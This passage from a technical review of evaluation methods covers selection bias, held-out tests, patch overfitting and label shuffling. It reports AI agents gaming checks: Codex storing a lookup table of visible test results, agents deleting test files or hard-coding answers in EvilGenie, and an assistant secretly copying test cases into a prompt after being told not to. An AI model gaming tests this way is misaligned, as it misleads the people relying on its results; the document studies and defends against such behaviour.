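with the same $K(N)$ as before. This estimates the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce if no strategy had any real advantage. A candidate has to beat both the incumbent and the bar, and the final winner must pass again at the end, when the count is higher.

The search can lower this bar by adding mediocre candidates. Suppose the next candidate's score equals the current average. It adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but the divisor in the sample variance rises from $N-1$ to $N$. The new variance is therefore $V(N-1)/N$, and its square root falls by a fraction of about $1/(2N)$. The other factor, $K(N) \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$, rises by a fraction of only about $1/(2N\ln N)$. Together,

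$$\Delta \ln B \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right),$$

which is negative once $N$ is at least 3. Gençay calls this *variance dilution*. Adding 30 exactly average candidates to a record of 30 lowers the bar by about 21%, so an incumbent that had failed might now pass without having changed.

Gençay proposes two defences. The first, a *variance floor*, replaces $V$ with a fixed minimum whenever the measured variance is lower. The floor was set at 0.120, based on earlier searches, so the bar is at least 0.88 after 100 candidates. The second, a *high-water mark*, lets the bar rise but never fall. This blocks dilution completely, but a few very different candidates early on can raise the bar for the rest of the run, which discourages exploration once a search has an accepted incumbent.

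To test the defences, Gençay replayed twelve recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average candidates into each. The plain bar fell by a median of 0.18. With the variance floor it fell by 0.05, and with the high-water mark it did not fall. A later candidate cleared the plain bar and became the new incumbent in four of the twelve searches, compared with one search under each defence.

There is less evidence that a language model will exploit the weakness unprompted. When the model was shown a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it was shown only the raw scores. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is too small to mean much, and each figure is the median of three runs.

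The study comprised 53 searches of up to about 100 candidates each, including some on exchange-traded funds and some with company accounts as extra data. All 16 searches without the bar returned a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it ended without a certified one. On the final test data, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio contained zero, including that of the one certified strategy, which had a ratio of 0.58 and an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

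A bar that correctly rejects lucky strategies could produce these results, but so could one that is too strict. The intervals extend about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so four years of data would often fail to confirm even a good strategy. Gençay did not plant a strategy with a known advantage, and says the study therefore cannot measure how often the bar rejects real discoveries. Planting one would be the obvious next step.

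The same caution applies to a rule that stops the search once the bar has stayed at or above the best score for three evaluations in a row. The rule ended runs after eight or nine trials and cut the cost of each from about $1.80 to $0.10. The saving is worthwhile if there is nothing to find, but the search would miss a good strategy that would first have appeared at trial 60.

Gençay sets the bar using the full number of candidates, despite finding that they amount to only six to eight independent ones. The smaller number would be more accurate, but a search could reduce it, and so lower the bar, by submitting near-duplicates. Using the full count makes the bar stricter than it needs to be but harder to game.

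### Selection by test score in AI-scientist systems

Correcting for the number of candidates requires knowing that number and which scores the search used to choose among them. Systems that automate a whole research project can obscure both. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each runs many machine-learning experiments and uses an internal reward function to choose which to develop or report. In both systems, this function has access to test-set results.

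To find out whether a system uses the test scores, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their results on the training and validation data. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the other condition, they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. They left everything else unchanged and ran 200 trials per condition for each system.

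| Candidate the system chose | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, control | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test scores influence their choice, The AI Scientist v2 much more strongly. A person might also hesitate over a candidate with excellent validation results and terrible test results, but once a test score has influenced the choice, it is no longer an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is.

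The experiment does not measure how much this inflates published results. If a system chose once among five equally good candidates, the winner's score would be too high by only about half a point, because the standard error at 80% accuracy on the 10,000-example test set is 0.4 points. The inflation grows when a system has a smaller test set or repeats the choice many times, as both systems can.

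Selecting a winner by its test results is also nearly impossible to detect from the finished paper, which normally describes only the winner. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify projects with this kind of selection in a set where half had it. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time, but still wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects. The logs also record how many candidates the system tried, which readers need to know to estimate how much of the winning score could be luck. Developers could prevent the problem by withholding test results from the reward function until the system has made its final choice.

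## Held-out tests and second evaluators

How much we can learn about a winning candidate from a withheld test depends on how that test differs from the one the search used. A *held-out test* applies the same scoring rule to new cases, and the results are never fed back to the search. A *held-out evaluator* applies a different scoring rule, which is also kept hidden from the search.

Testing on new inputs catches a program that looks up memorised answers, but it would not catch GenProg's program, which returns an empty list. An empty list always counts as sorted, so rejecting it requires a different check, such as comparing the output's elements with the input's.

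### Plausible and correct patches

The best evidence on both kinds of check comes from automated program repair. Systems such as GenProg start with a program that fails at least one test in a suite, then try changes until every test passes. GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They ran each patched program on the original test inputs and called the patch *plausible* if every output was correct. They then studied each plausible patch to see whether it repaired the defect, and wrote a new test to expose each one that did not.

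| System | Defects reported as repaired | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Defects correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave wrong output on the inputs used to validate them, leaving 110. The 304 had passed because of flaws in the scoring, which new inputs would not have fixed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. PHP's test script was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could pass.

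The drop from 110 to 5 was due to overfitting. The patches that failed gave the right output on the old inputs but not on new ones. Of the 110, 104 amounted to deleting code or returning early. Often the only test of a feature was the one that failed, so removing the feature also removed the failure. One set of patches deleted an overflow check in libtiff and reopened a known security hole. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three defects and plausible ones for 27, at least as many as any of the three more elaborate systems.

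Qi and colleagues wrote their new tests after seeing the patches, so their figures measure how many patches were wrong, not how many an ordinary held-out suite would have caught. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), used suites that did not depend on the patches. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a first-year programming course. For each program, the instructor had written six to nine tests from the task description. A second suite of six to ten tests, mostly generated by the tool KLEE, exercised every branch of a reference solution. They used one suite to guide the repair and the other to grade it.

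GenProg and RSRepair (called TrpAutoRepair in the study) were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to break a test as to fix one. Suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, as did using the instructor's tests instead of generated ones. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the results provide little evidence about large software.

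Until then, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), repair researchers had seldom measured whether patches were correct. Many then tried to strengthen the test suites by generating new inputs. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried this on 224 bugs and found that the extra tests changed the patches but did not turn wrong ones into right ones. A generated input comes without a correct answer. If the tool takes the expected answer from the faulty program, the new test can protect behaviour that already works but can't specify what the repair should change. Lo, Le Goues and their co-authors also found overfitting in semantics-based repair, which derives patches from logical constraints rather than by trial and error.

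### Moving the new tests inside the loop

A held-out test works best as a final gate outside the search loop. Designers run it once, on the winning candidate, after the search ends, and don't use the result to choose another candidate. If they add the test to the search after it catches a problem, the candidates may well improve, but the test becomes part of the proxy score and is no longer an independent check.

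Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts used with GenProg, added the tests that had exposed each wrong patch, and ran the search again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects. All 13 passed the enlarged suite, but all were wrong. After they added two more tests, the search produced no patches.

Returning no patch is better than returning a wrong one, but a better evaluator does not help if the search cannot generate a correct patch. The search space of SPR, a later system than GenProg, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes a general pattern of a few correct patches among many more that merely pass the tests. A search that stops at the first passing patch will therefore usually stop at a wrong one.

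### Larger programs and combined features

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, brought the two-suite design to modern coding agents. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a candidate $c$, the gap is

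$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c),$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Most visible scores were nearly perfect, but hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in the abstract). However, size alone is a poor predictor ($R^2 = 0.21$).

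The most extreme case described in detail involves a C compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table, but checking the hidden scores would have led it to keep the real compiler instead.

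Zhao and colleagues treat any drop in pass rate from visible to hidden tests as a sign of gaming, which seems too broad because the hidden tests are harder as well as new. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a program would pass 95% of single-feature tests but only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of tests that need four features. Ordinary bugs would then produce a gap of 14 points. The paper's cases fit this explanation. Its most common failure was code such as a database that handled each SQL command separately and could not combine them. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones without memorising anything, and the paper describes deliberate exploits as rare. A hidden set of new single-feature tests would help to distinguish memorisation from difficulty.

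The study also measured the gap when the search had access to combined tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Showing the agent harder tests helps when it can write the required code but had no reason to. The smaller database gap is also a weaker guarantee than it looks, because the search has now optimised against the type of test in the hidden suite.

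### Hidden tests, judges and file checks compared

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways to detect gaming. They gave three coding agents (Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) 154 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem, the researchers withheld a random 30% of the tests (at most ten), checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked language models to judge the final code. People reviewed the runs that any method flagged.

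The table excludes nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests and covers the other 145. Its counts for hidden tests and file checks were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | What it flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 9 programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one | 4 were honest attempts; 3 faulty shortcuts passed every test |
| File checks | 5 deletions and 1 edit of the test script, all by Gemini | all 6 solutions were correct; missed all 4 programs with hard-coded answers |
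| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude runs only) | gaming and faulty shortcuts in the code | 1 false alarm, no known misses |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge was highly effective and that hidden tests added little. That is reasonable if the aim is to find gaming, but a search has to reject faulty programs whatever the cause. The hidden tests correctly rejected the four honest attempts, because three were too slow and the fourth missed an edge case. If all faults count, the hidden tests caught nine of the twelve known faulty programs with perfect visible scores.

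The three programs that passed the hidden tests were Claude's. They used shortcuts that happened to work on the benchmark's poorly chosen test cases. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same suite, so they had the same weakness. The programs were discovered only because a language model read the code, which is a different scoring rule.

With the nine faulty problems included, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of the legitimate Codex and Claude runs and missed two of the twelve cases that the reviewers counted as gaming. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed six. The true miss rates could be higher, because people did not review every unflagged program and may never have seen one that fooled every method. Contest solutions are also short, and judges may do worse on larger programs.

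Hidden tests look much stronger against plain memorisation. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic contest problems and inspected 700 of its solutions to 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty contained a gaming pattern. Of these, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm. The audit provides little evidence about flawed scoring rules.

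Running the hidden tests before the language-model judge makes sense because the tests usually cost less than a model call, and the judge then has to read only the programs that passed.

### Prompts that contain the test

Test cases can be copied into a prompt as easily as into a program. One developer was using a prompt with a few labelled examples as a classifier, and asked an AI assistant to add new, varied examples. The assistant copied in failing test cases instead. When the developer objected, it again added test cases, in a form that was harder to spot.

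Suppose a spam classifier labels 30 of 40 test messages correctly, and an assistant copies the ten failures and their correct labels into the classifier's prompt. The score can rise from 75% to 100% without any improvement on other messages. Testing the classifier on 40 new messages would reveal this. A simple second evaluator that compares the prompt with the test set would also reveal the copying, although it could miss paraphrases. Accidental or deliberate copying is harder if the assistant sees only a description of the kinds of message the classifier gets wrong, not the test messages themselves.

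### Fixed seeds

A random seed is a number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, so an evaluator that reuses its seeds generates the same test cases every time. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its guide to AlphaEvolve, recommends using fixed seeds during the search and then validating the winning candidates on held-out data.

Fixed seeds make comparisons much more precise. Suppose that candidates plan delivery routes on randomly generated maps. Differences in difficulty between maps change every candidate's score by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each candidate's score also has its own variation, with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the difference between two candidates, $A$ and $B$, is then

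$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \begin{cases} 2(10^2 + 2^2) = 208 & \text{on different maps} \\ 2 \times 2^2 = 8 & \text{on the same map.} \end{cases}$$

With separate maps for each candidate, the evaluator needs 26 times as many to get the same precision.

The drawback is that the search is scored on the same 20 maps every round, so over 1,000 rounds it can adapt to their peculiarities. Validation on new maps will reveal this, but only after the search has used all its rounds.

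A compromise is to change the seeds periodically and rescore the surviving candidates on the new maps. Each change requires one extra evaluation per survivor. For a population of 100, changing seeds every 50 rounds adds 100 evaluations for every 50 new candidates, which triples the total. Changing them every 500 rounds adds only 20%. A (1+1) search has only one incumbent to rescore, so it can change seeds much more often for the same overhead.

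Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds and held-out validation against candidates that exploit the evaluation function, for example through floating-point edge cases. Held-out data alone may miss such an exploit, so the other precautions in its guide are more useful here. One is to run each candidate twice on the same input and compare the outputs, which catches programs that rely on lucky random choices. Another is to be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it may have stored the answer.

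Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a second page of the guide, lists "out-of-sample validation" among the performance tests that feed AlphaEvolve's score. For a search over machine-learning programs, this means training each candidate on one dataset and scoring it on another. The score on the second dataset is a good target for the search, but validating the winner then requires a third dataset, because the search has already used the second to choose among candidates.

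### Shared blind spots

A held-out test set can fail even when the search has had no access to it, if the visible and hidden tests share a source of error. Wu and colleagues encountered this problem when they built the training data for X-Coder. Their synthetic problems had no official answers, so they asked language models for several solutions to each problem and treated the most common output as correct. They used half of the tests to pick the best solution and the other half to confirm the choice.

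The second half of the tests protects against a solution that fits only the first, but it cannot catch a mistake that most of the solutions share, because the same vote supplied the answers for both halves. When Wu and colleagues tried the vote on 500 problems with known answers, using eight solutions per problem, it was wrong on 5.3% of test outputs. Mixing models helped in a separate comparison, where two solutions from each of two models gave 92.6% accuracy, against 89.9% for four from one model. People who checked 150 of the finished synthetic problems still found that 12.7% of the selected solutions were wrong.

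The measurement can also be wrong in a way that no split will reveal. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project that analyses live concert recordings, in which a ninety-second rule for identifying improvised passages labelled several minutes of composed music as a jam. The rule would have made the same mistake on a perfectly separate hold-out. Someone had to compare the rule's output with the music to find the mistake.

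### Tests that ask for too much

A hidden test can also reject a good candidate by requiring something the task never mentioned. In some of the nine faulty problems in EvilGenie, several outputs were valid but the tests accepted only one. In others, some test cases broke the problem's rules. In one problem the accepted answer was arbitrary, so an agent had almost no way to pass except by copying it or changing the tests.

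Agents hard-coded answers far more often on these problems. Codex did so on four of the nine, Claude on three and Gemini on two, compared with four cases in 435 runs on the sound problems. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. A team that blamed these failures only on the agents would miss the fault in its own tests.

For every task, SpecBench includes a reference solution that passes both suites. This proves that the tests can be passed, but not that they accept every valid solution, since a reference solution can easily rely on the test writer's unstated assumptions. A better check is to run the hidden tests on several correct solutions written by people who have not seen the tests.

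### Splits at the wrong unit

The concert project's first hold-out failed because Meiklejohn divided the data in a way that allowed the same performance into both the training and held-out sets. No row was in both sets, but each row contained a pair of performances, and one performance could belong to several pairs. The model could therefore train on A with B and then be tested on A with C.

This kind of leak can affect almost every row. If each performance appears in five pairs and a random 80% of pairs go into training, a performance in a held-out pair has a $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%, chance of also appearing in the training set.

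The right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim. A test of whether a model can recognise a song in a new performance must keep all copies of each performance on the same side of the split. Songs from the same night still share a venue, a sound mix and a crowd, so Meiklejohn keeps whole shows together for broader claims. In a program search, the equivalent mistake is to split test cases at random when many come from the same template, which puts related cases on both sides.

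Derived data needs the same care, because a threshold chosen using held-out results carries information about the held-out set into every later program that uses it. One of the project's integrity checks passed because it compared two numbers from the same contaminated calculation. The clean-up after this failure and the jam-rule failure removed 1,120 derived files.

### What each reuse costs

A final gate loses value each time designers act on its result, for the reasons behind the earlier bounds on feedback. Suppose a gate lets through a quarter of faulty programs, as EvilGenie's hidden tests did in that small sample. If designers respond to each rejection by submitting another faulty winner, and the attempts are independent, the chance that one gets through within five attempts is $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%.

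The leak can happen without an automated loop. A researcher passes information from the test to the next candidate by reading the hold-out's errors and then adding a feature, dropping some awkward cases or adjusting a threshold. An agent that reads the evaluation report does the same. Starting a new branch of the code or asking a different agent to rerun the test does not undo the leak.

A held-out test stops being independent only for the candidates and claims that its result influenced. Meiklejohn reuses opened recordings for debugging and keeps a smaller sealed set for one frozen candidate. Before opening that set, the project fixes the candidate's hash and the scoring policy, and afterwards it permanently records which candidate was tested on it. New concerts provide fresh tests, but once a concert's result has influenced the work, it is no longer a fresh test for later versions.

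## Shuffled label mappings

New test cases are expensive when people have to label them by hand. An evaluator can reuse its existing cases by changing which label stands for which class. A *class* is a group of things, such as billing complaints, and a *label* is the name a candidate has to output for it. A *shuffled label mapping* randomly reassigns labels to classes. The evaluator draws a new mapping between evaluations, so a candidate gains nothing by storing an old one.

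Shuffling label mappings suits searches whose candidates, such as learning rules, classifiers or prompts, are supposed to learn from examples. In each evaluation, the candidate receives a few labelled examples and then has to label new items. If the mapping never changes, the search can write it into the candidate, which then doesn't need the examples.

### Relabelling step by step

Suppose the search is for a prompt that can sort customer messages according to any labelled examples a user gives. Every evaluation shows one billing complaint labelled A, one late delivery labelled B and one return labelled C, followed by 60 new messages. A prompt that contains the line "billing is A, late deliveries are B, returns are C" can score 100% even if the examples are deleted, but it fails when a user's examples label billing complaints B.

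To catch this prompt, the evaluator does the following.

1. Draw a random permutation of the labels, such as A→C, B→A, C→B.
2. Apply it to the labels of the examples.
3. Apply the same permutation to the answer key.
4. Run the candidate on the relabelled examples and the new messages, and score its answers against the new key.
5. Draw another permutation for the next evaluation.

The candidate receives the relabelled examples but not the permutation or the key. A prompt that uses the examples loses no accuracy, because the billing example now carries the label C. The prompt with the stored mapping still answers A for billing complaints, and under this permutation it gets every message wrong.

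### What a memorised mapping scores

Let there be $k$ labels and let $\pi$ be the random permutation. An item whose old label was $y$ now has the label $\pi(y)$, which is equally likely to be any of the $k$. A candidate that ignores the examples picks its answer $a$ without any information about $\pi$, so

$$\Pr[a = \pi(y)] = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Its expected accuracy is therefore $1/k$, whatever mapping it has stored. This is true even if some classes are more common than others.

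The score from a single shuffle can be far from the average. With three equally common classes, one of the six permutations changes nothing, so the memorised mapping scores 100%. Three permutations leave one class with its old label, giving a score of 33%, and two change all three labels, giving 0%. A random permutation of $k$ labels changes nothing with probability $1/k!$.

| Number of labels | Expected accuracy of a memorised mapping | Chance that no label changes | Chance that every label changes |
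|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 1 in 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 1 in 120 | 37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 3,628,800 | 37% |

Shuffling is weakest with two labels, because half of all draws leave them unchanged. If an honest prompt scores 85%, a memorised mapping beats it in half of all single-draw comparisons. Averaging over ten draws reduces that to about 1%, since at least nine of the ten would have to leave the labels unchanged. But if a search tries 100 such candidates, each with its own ten draws, there is still about a 66% chance that at least one beats the honest prompt.

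Scoring every candidate under both mappings is safer than always reversing the labels. Reversing them once exposes a mapping that an earlier search stored, but if the evaluator always reverses them, the next search can store the reversed mapping. When both mappings are used, a candidate that ignores the examples and gets a share $a$ of the items right under one mapping gets $1-a$ right under the other, so its average is exactly 50%.

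With more labels, the evaluator can rotate them (A→B, B→C, C→A and so on) until every class has had every label once. A memorised mapping then averages exactly $1/k$ over $k$ runs. But one example reveals the whole rotation, so the candidate has less to learn than under a random permutation.

If the evaluator draws label mappings at random instead, it should test every candidate in a comparison, including the incumbent, on the same draws. Otherwise, a candidate that memorised one mapping could survive because of a single lucky draw.

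### Evidence from meta-learning

Most of the evidence comes from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks from a few examples. An inner loop learns one task from its examples, and an outer loop adjusts the learner across many tasks. The outer loop acts as the search. It usually adjusts weights gradually instead of keeping the best of many candidates, but it still favours anything that lowers the error on its training tasks.

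In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed the effect of keeping labels fixed across tasks. They used MAML, which looks for starting weights that let a model learn a task in a few training steps on its examples. One test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. In each task, the model gets one example of each of 20 characters and has to label new drawings. Researchers normally assign the 20 labels at random for each task, but Yin and colleagues gave every training character one permanent label. They ran a similar test with five classes of photographs from Mini-ImageNet.

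| Test and method, with fixed labels | Accuracy on training tasks before using the examples | Accuracy on new classes after using them | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, MAML | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Omniglot, MR-MAML | 5.0% | 83.3% | 5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20% |
| Mini-ImageNet, MR-MAML | 20.0% | 43.6% | 20% |

MAML labelled almost every training character correctly before it had used a single example, so it had stored the mapping in its starting weights. On new characters, where it needed the examples, it did little better than guessing. MR-MAML is Yin and colleagues' own remedy, which leaves the labels fixed and makes memorising costly. It adds the penalty

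$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

to the training loss. Here $q(\theta)$ is the distribution of the weights that do not adapt to each task, $r(\theta)$ is a fixed normal distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first departs from the second. Storing information about the training tasks in those weights increases the penalty, while reading it from the examples does not.

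Whether a run memorises can depend on chance. With five examples per character, MAML's accuracy on new Omniglot characters averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points. Its accuracy before using the examples varied even more, so some runs had probably memorised the labels while others had learned to adapt. In a separate experiment on predicting object orientation, the runs that memorised had lower training error than those that used the examples, so a search that kept the run with the best training score would have picked one that memorised.

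An evaluator with fixed labels can easily make the measurement in the first column of figures by running each candidate once without the examples. If the $k$ classes are equally common, an accuracy well above $1/k$ means the candidate is getting the labels from somewhere else.

### How much relabelling helps

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) compared three set-ups to separate the effect of relabelling, which Yin and colleagues did not measure by itself, from the effect of more varied tasks. The first divided the training classes into fixed groups and never changed the labels. The second kept the groups but shuffled the labels within each. The third drew a new group of classes for every task, which shuffled the labels and also varied which classes appeared together. The table gives accuracy on new classes.

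| Test and method | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | New groups, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Prototypical Networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Matching Networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

For MAML on Mini-ImageNet, shuffling the labels accounts for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained. Shuffling also added 7.3 points on D'Claw, a small set of photographs of objects in a robot's claw, even though the set has only two labels, right orientation and wrong orientation. With two labels, half of the shuffles leave the mapping unchanged, but over many tasks the model sees both mappings.

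Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks are a useful control because they cannot store a label mapping. Both compare a new image with the examples and take the label from the most similar ones. Shuffling the labels made no difference to either network. Both still gained about five points from new groups, so that gain must come from something other than unlearning fixed labels.

The Omniglot row shows that memorising isn't inevitable. When Rajendran and colleagues stopped training early and used tasks with five characters instead of 20, MAML reached 98% even with fixed labels. They attribute this result to the large amount of training data.

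They also explain the effect in terms of information, and compare the permutation to an encryption key. Let $X$ be an item, $Y$ its original label, $Y'$ its new label and $\epsilon$ the random key. Their theorem states that

$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\epsilon),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The candidate has to recover the added uncertainty from the examples. The theorem applies only when an item and its new label together determine the key. A swap of two labels or a rotation meets this condition if every item has one right class, but a full permutation of three or more labels does not, because several permutations can give the same item the same label. Rajendran and colleagues treat that case separately. The new label of any one item is then uniformly distributed, so with five labels each question gains $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of uncertainty, less than the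 $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits in the whole permutation.

### When the answer is a number

Yin and colleagues argued that relabelling doesn't work for every task. In their orientation task, a model sees images of an object and must predict its angle relative to a reference position specific to that object. With only 50 training objects, the model can memorise every reference position, and relabelling can't prevent this because angles have no label names to permute.

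As a substitute, Rajendran and colleagues added the same random offset to the angles in the examples and in the answer key. This moves the reference position, so the model has to work out the new one from the examples. MAML's mean squared error on new objects fell from 3.74 to 2.34. That result comes from four fixed offsets, because the first version drew offsets from a continuous range and was too hard for MAML to learn. An evaluator that copies the method should therefore check that a good candidate can still solve the altered task.

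Some tasks don't allow labels to be shuffled. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends medication from a patient's symptoms and adapts to the patient's medical history. It might memorise the training patients and ignore the history, but nobody can randomly reassign drugs to symptoms, because the system has to know the real connection between them. The system can still be trained with a penalty such as MR-MAML's and tested on new patients.

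### Other kinds of shuffling

Three other procedures also shuffle something but test for different faults.

| What the evaluator shuffles | What it can detect | Result for a candidate or judge without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Label names, in the examples and the key alike | a stored mapping | same accuracy as before |
| Answers among the items | a score that needs no link between item and answer | accuracy falls to the chance level |
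| Order of the options or fields | a preference for certain positions | same answers as before |
| Names of the systems under comparison | a judge that favours a particular system | same ratings as before |

Shuffling the answers among the items breaks the link between input and label, so that no candidate can do better than chance. It gives a *chance baseline*, which is often higher than $1/k$. If $p_j$ is the share of items whose answer is label $j$, and $q_j$ the share of items to which the candidate gives that label, the expected accuracy after shuffling is

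$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j q_j.$$

Suppose 90% of messages are genuine and 10% are spam, and a classifier labels 90% of all messages genuine. Its chance baseline is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so a measured accuracy of 85% is only 3 percentage points better than chance.

A more thorough version shuffles the answers before the search starts and runs the whole search on them. The winner's score then measures how well the search can do when there is nothing to learn, including the effect of selection luck. This doubles the compute required. In a small example of what such a run can reveal, Dwork and colleagues found that an ordinary selection procedure scored 63% on random labels.

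*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how much an image model memorises by how well it can predict random labels attached to its training images. Penalising this ability improved accuracy on new images. As a control, the researchers broke the link between each image and its random label by reshuffling the labels on every pass through the data. The model's accuracy on these labels stayed at about $1/n$, the rate for guessing, and the improvement on new images disappeared. This supports their claim that the improvement came from less memorising rather than from a side effect of the penalty.

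A control has to be scored the same way as the real condition. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which studies the internal features of language models, applies the same scoring rule to shuffled and real labels. If an evaluator reported the best of ten attempts on real labels but only a single attempt on shuffled ones, the extra attempts alone could produce a gap in scores.

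### Option order in tests of language models

If the right answer comes first in 40% of a test's four-option questions, a candidate that always picks the first option scores 40%. Rotating the options so that the right answer appears once in each position lowers that score to 25%. In multiple-choice tests the letters usually stay in place while the options move, so a preference for the first position produces the same results as a preference for the letter A. Separating the two requires shuffling the letters independently.

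Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TUPLE-Bench*, used an order check on part of their own evaluator. They studied whether decision services that return a category with probabilities reveal, through this output, a confidential cause behind the decision. A separate program, the decoder, receives the output and two possible causes, and estimates the probability of each cause. When the researchers reverse the order of the causes, the two probabilities must swap to within $10^{-12}$, so a decoder that gave 0.7 and 0.3 must now give 0.3 and 0.7.

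The check detects only dependence on order, so a decoder that always gives "sorting backlog" 70%, whatever the evidence, would pass it. Yang and colleagues also match each probability to its category by name rather than position, so that a different order cannot corrupt the scoring. They measure the score of a decoder given no output from the service, instead of assuming it performs at chance. It scores exactly 50%, because the cases come in pairs that look identical to this decoder but have opposite answers.

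Another part of the same benchmark keeps the options in a fixed order. Each model is instructed to choose WITHHOLD if naming the cause would break confidentiality, and that option always comes last, after sixteen causes in alphabetical order. The nine models chose it in 0% to 98.96% of cases. Some of that spread could be due to position, and repeating a sample of cases with WITHHOLD in other places would show how much.

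Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to order. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tosato and others in which question order affected language models' results on personality tests. That finding concerns questionnaires, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a search over classifiers.

### Hiding which system produced an output

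Fu and colleagues built software for role-playing agents with a lasting personality and compared it with simpler versions, using dialogue from a television character. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 5 in three separate calls. To prevent the model from favouring the full system by name, the researchers replaced the versions' names with random labels, using a new assignment for each call, and restored the names only after all the ratings were complete.

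Blinding matters most when the differences are small. The full system averaged 4.48, and a version whose personality never changed averaged 4.45. Even a slight preference for the words "full system" could have produced that gap. Labels matter much less in the comparison with a version that had no personality profile, which averaged 2.77.

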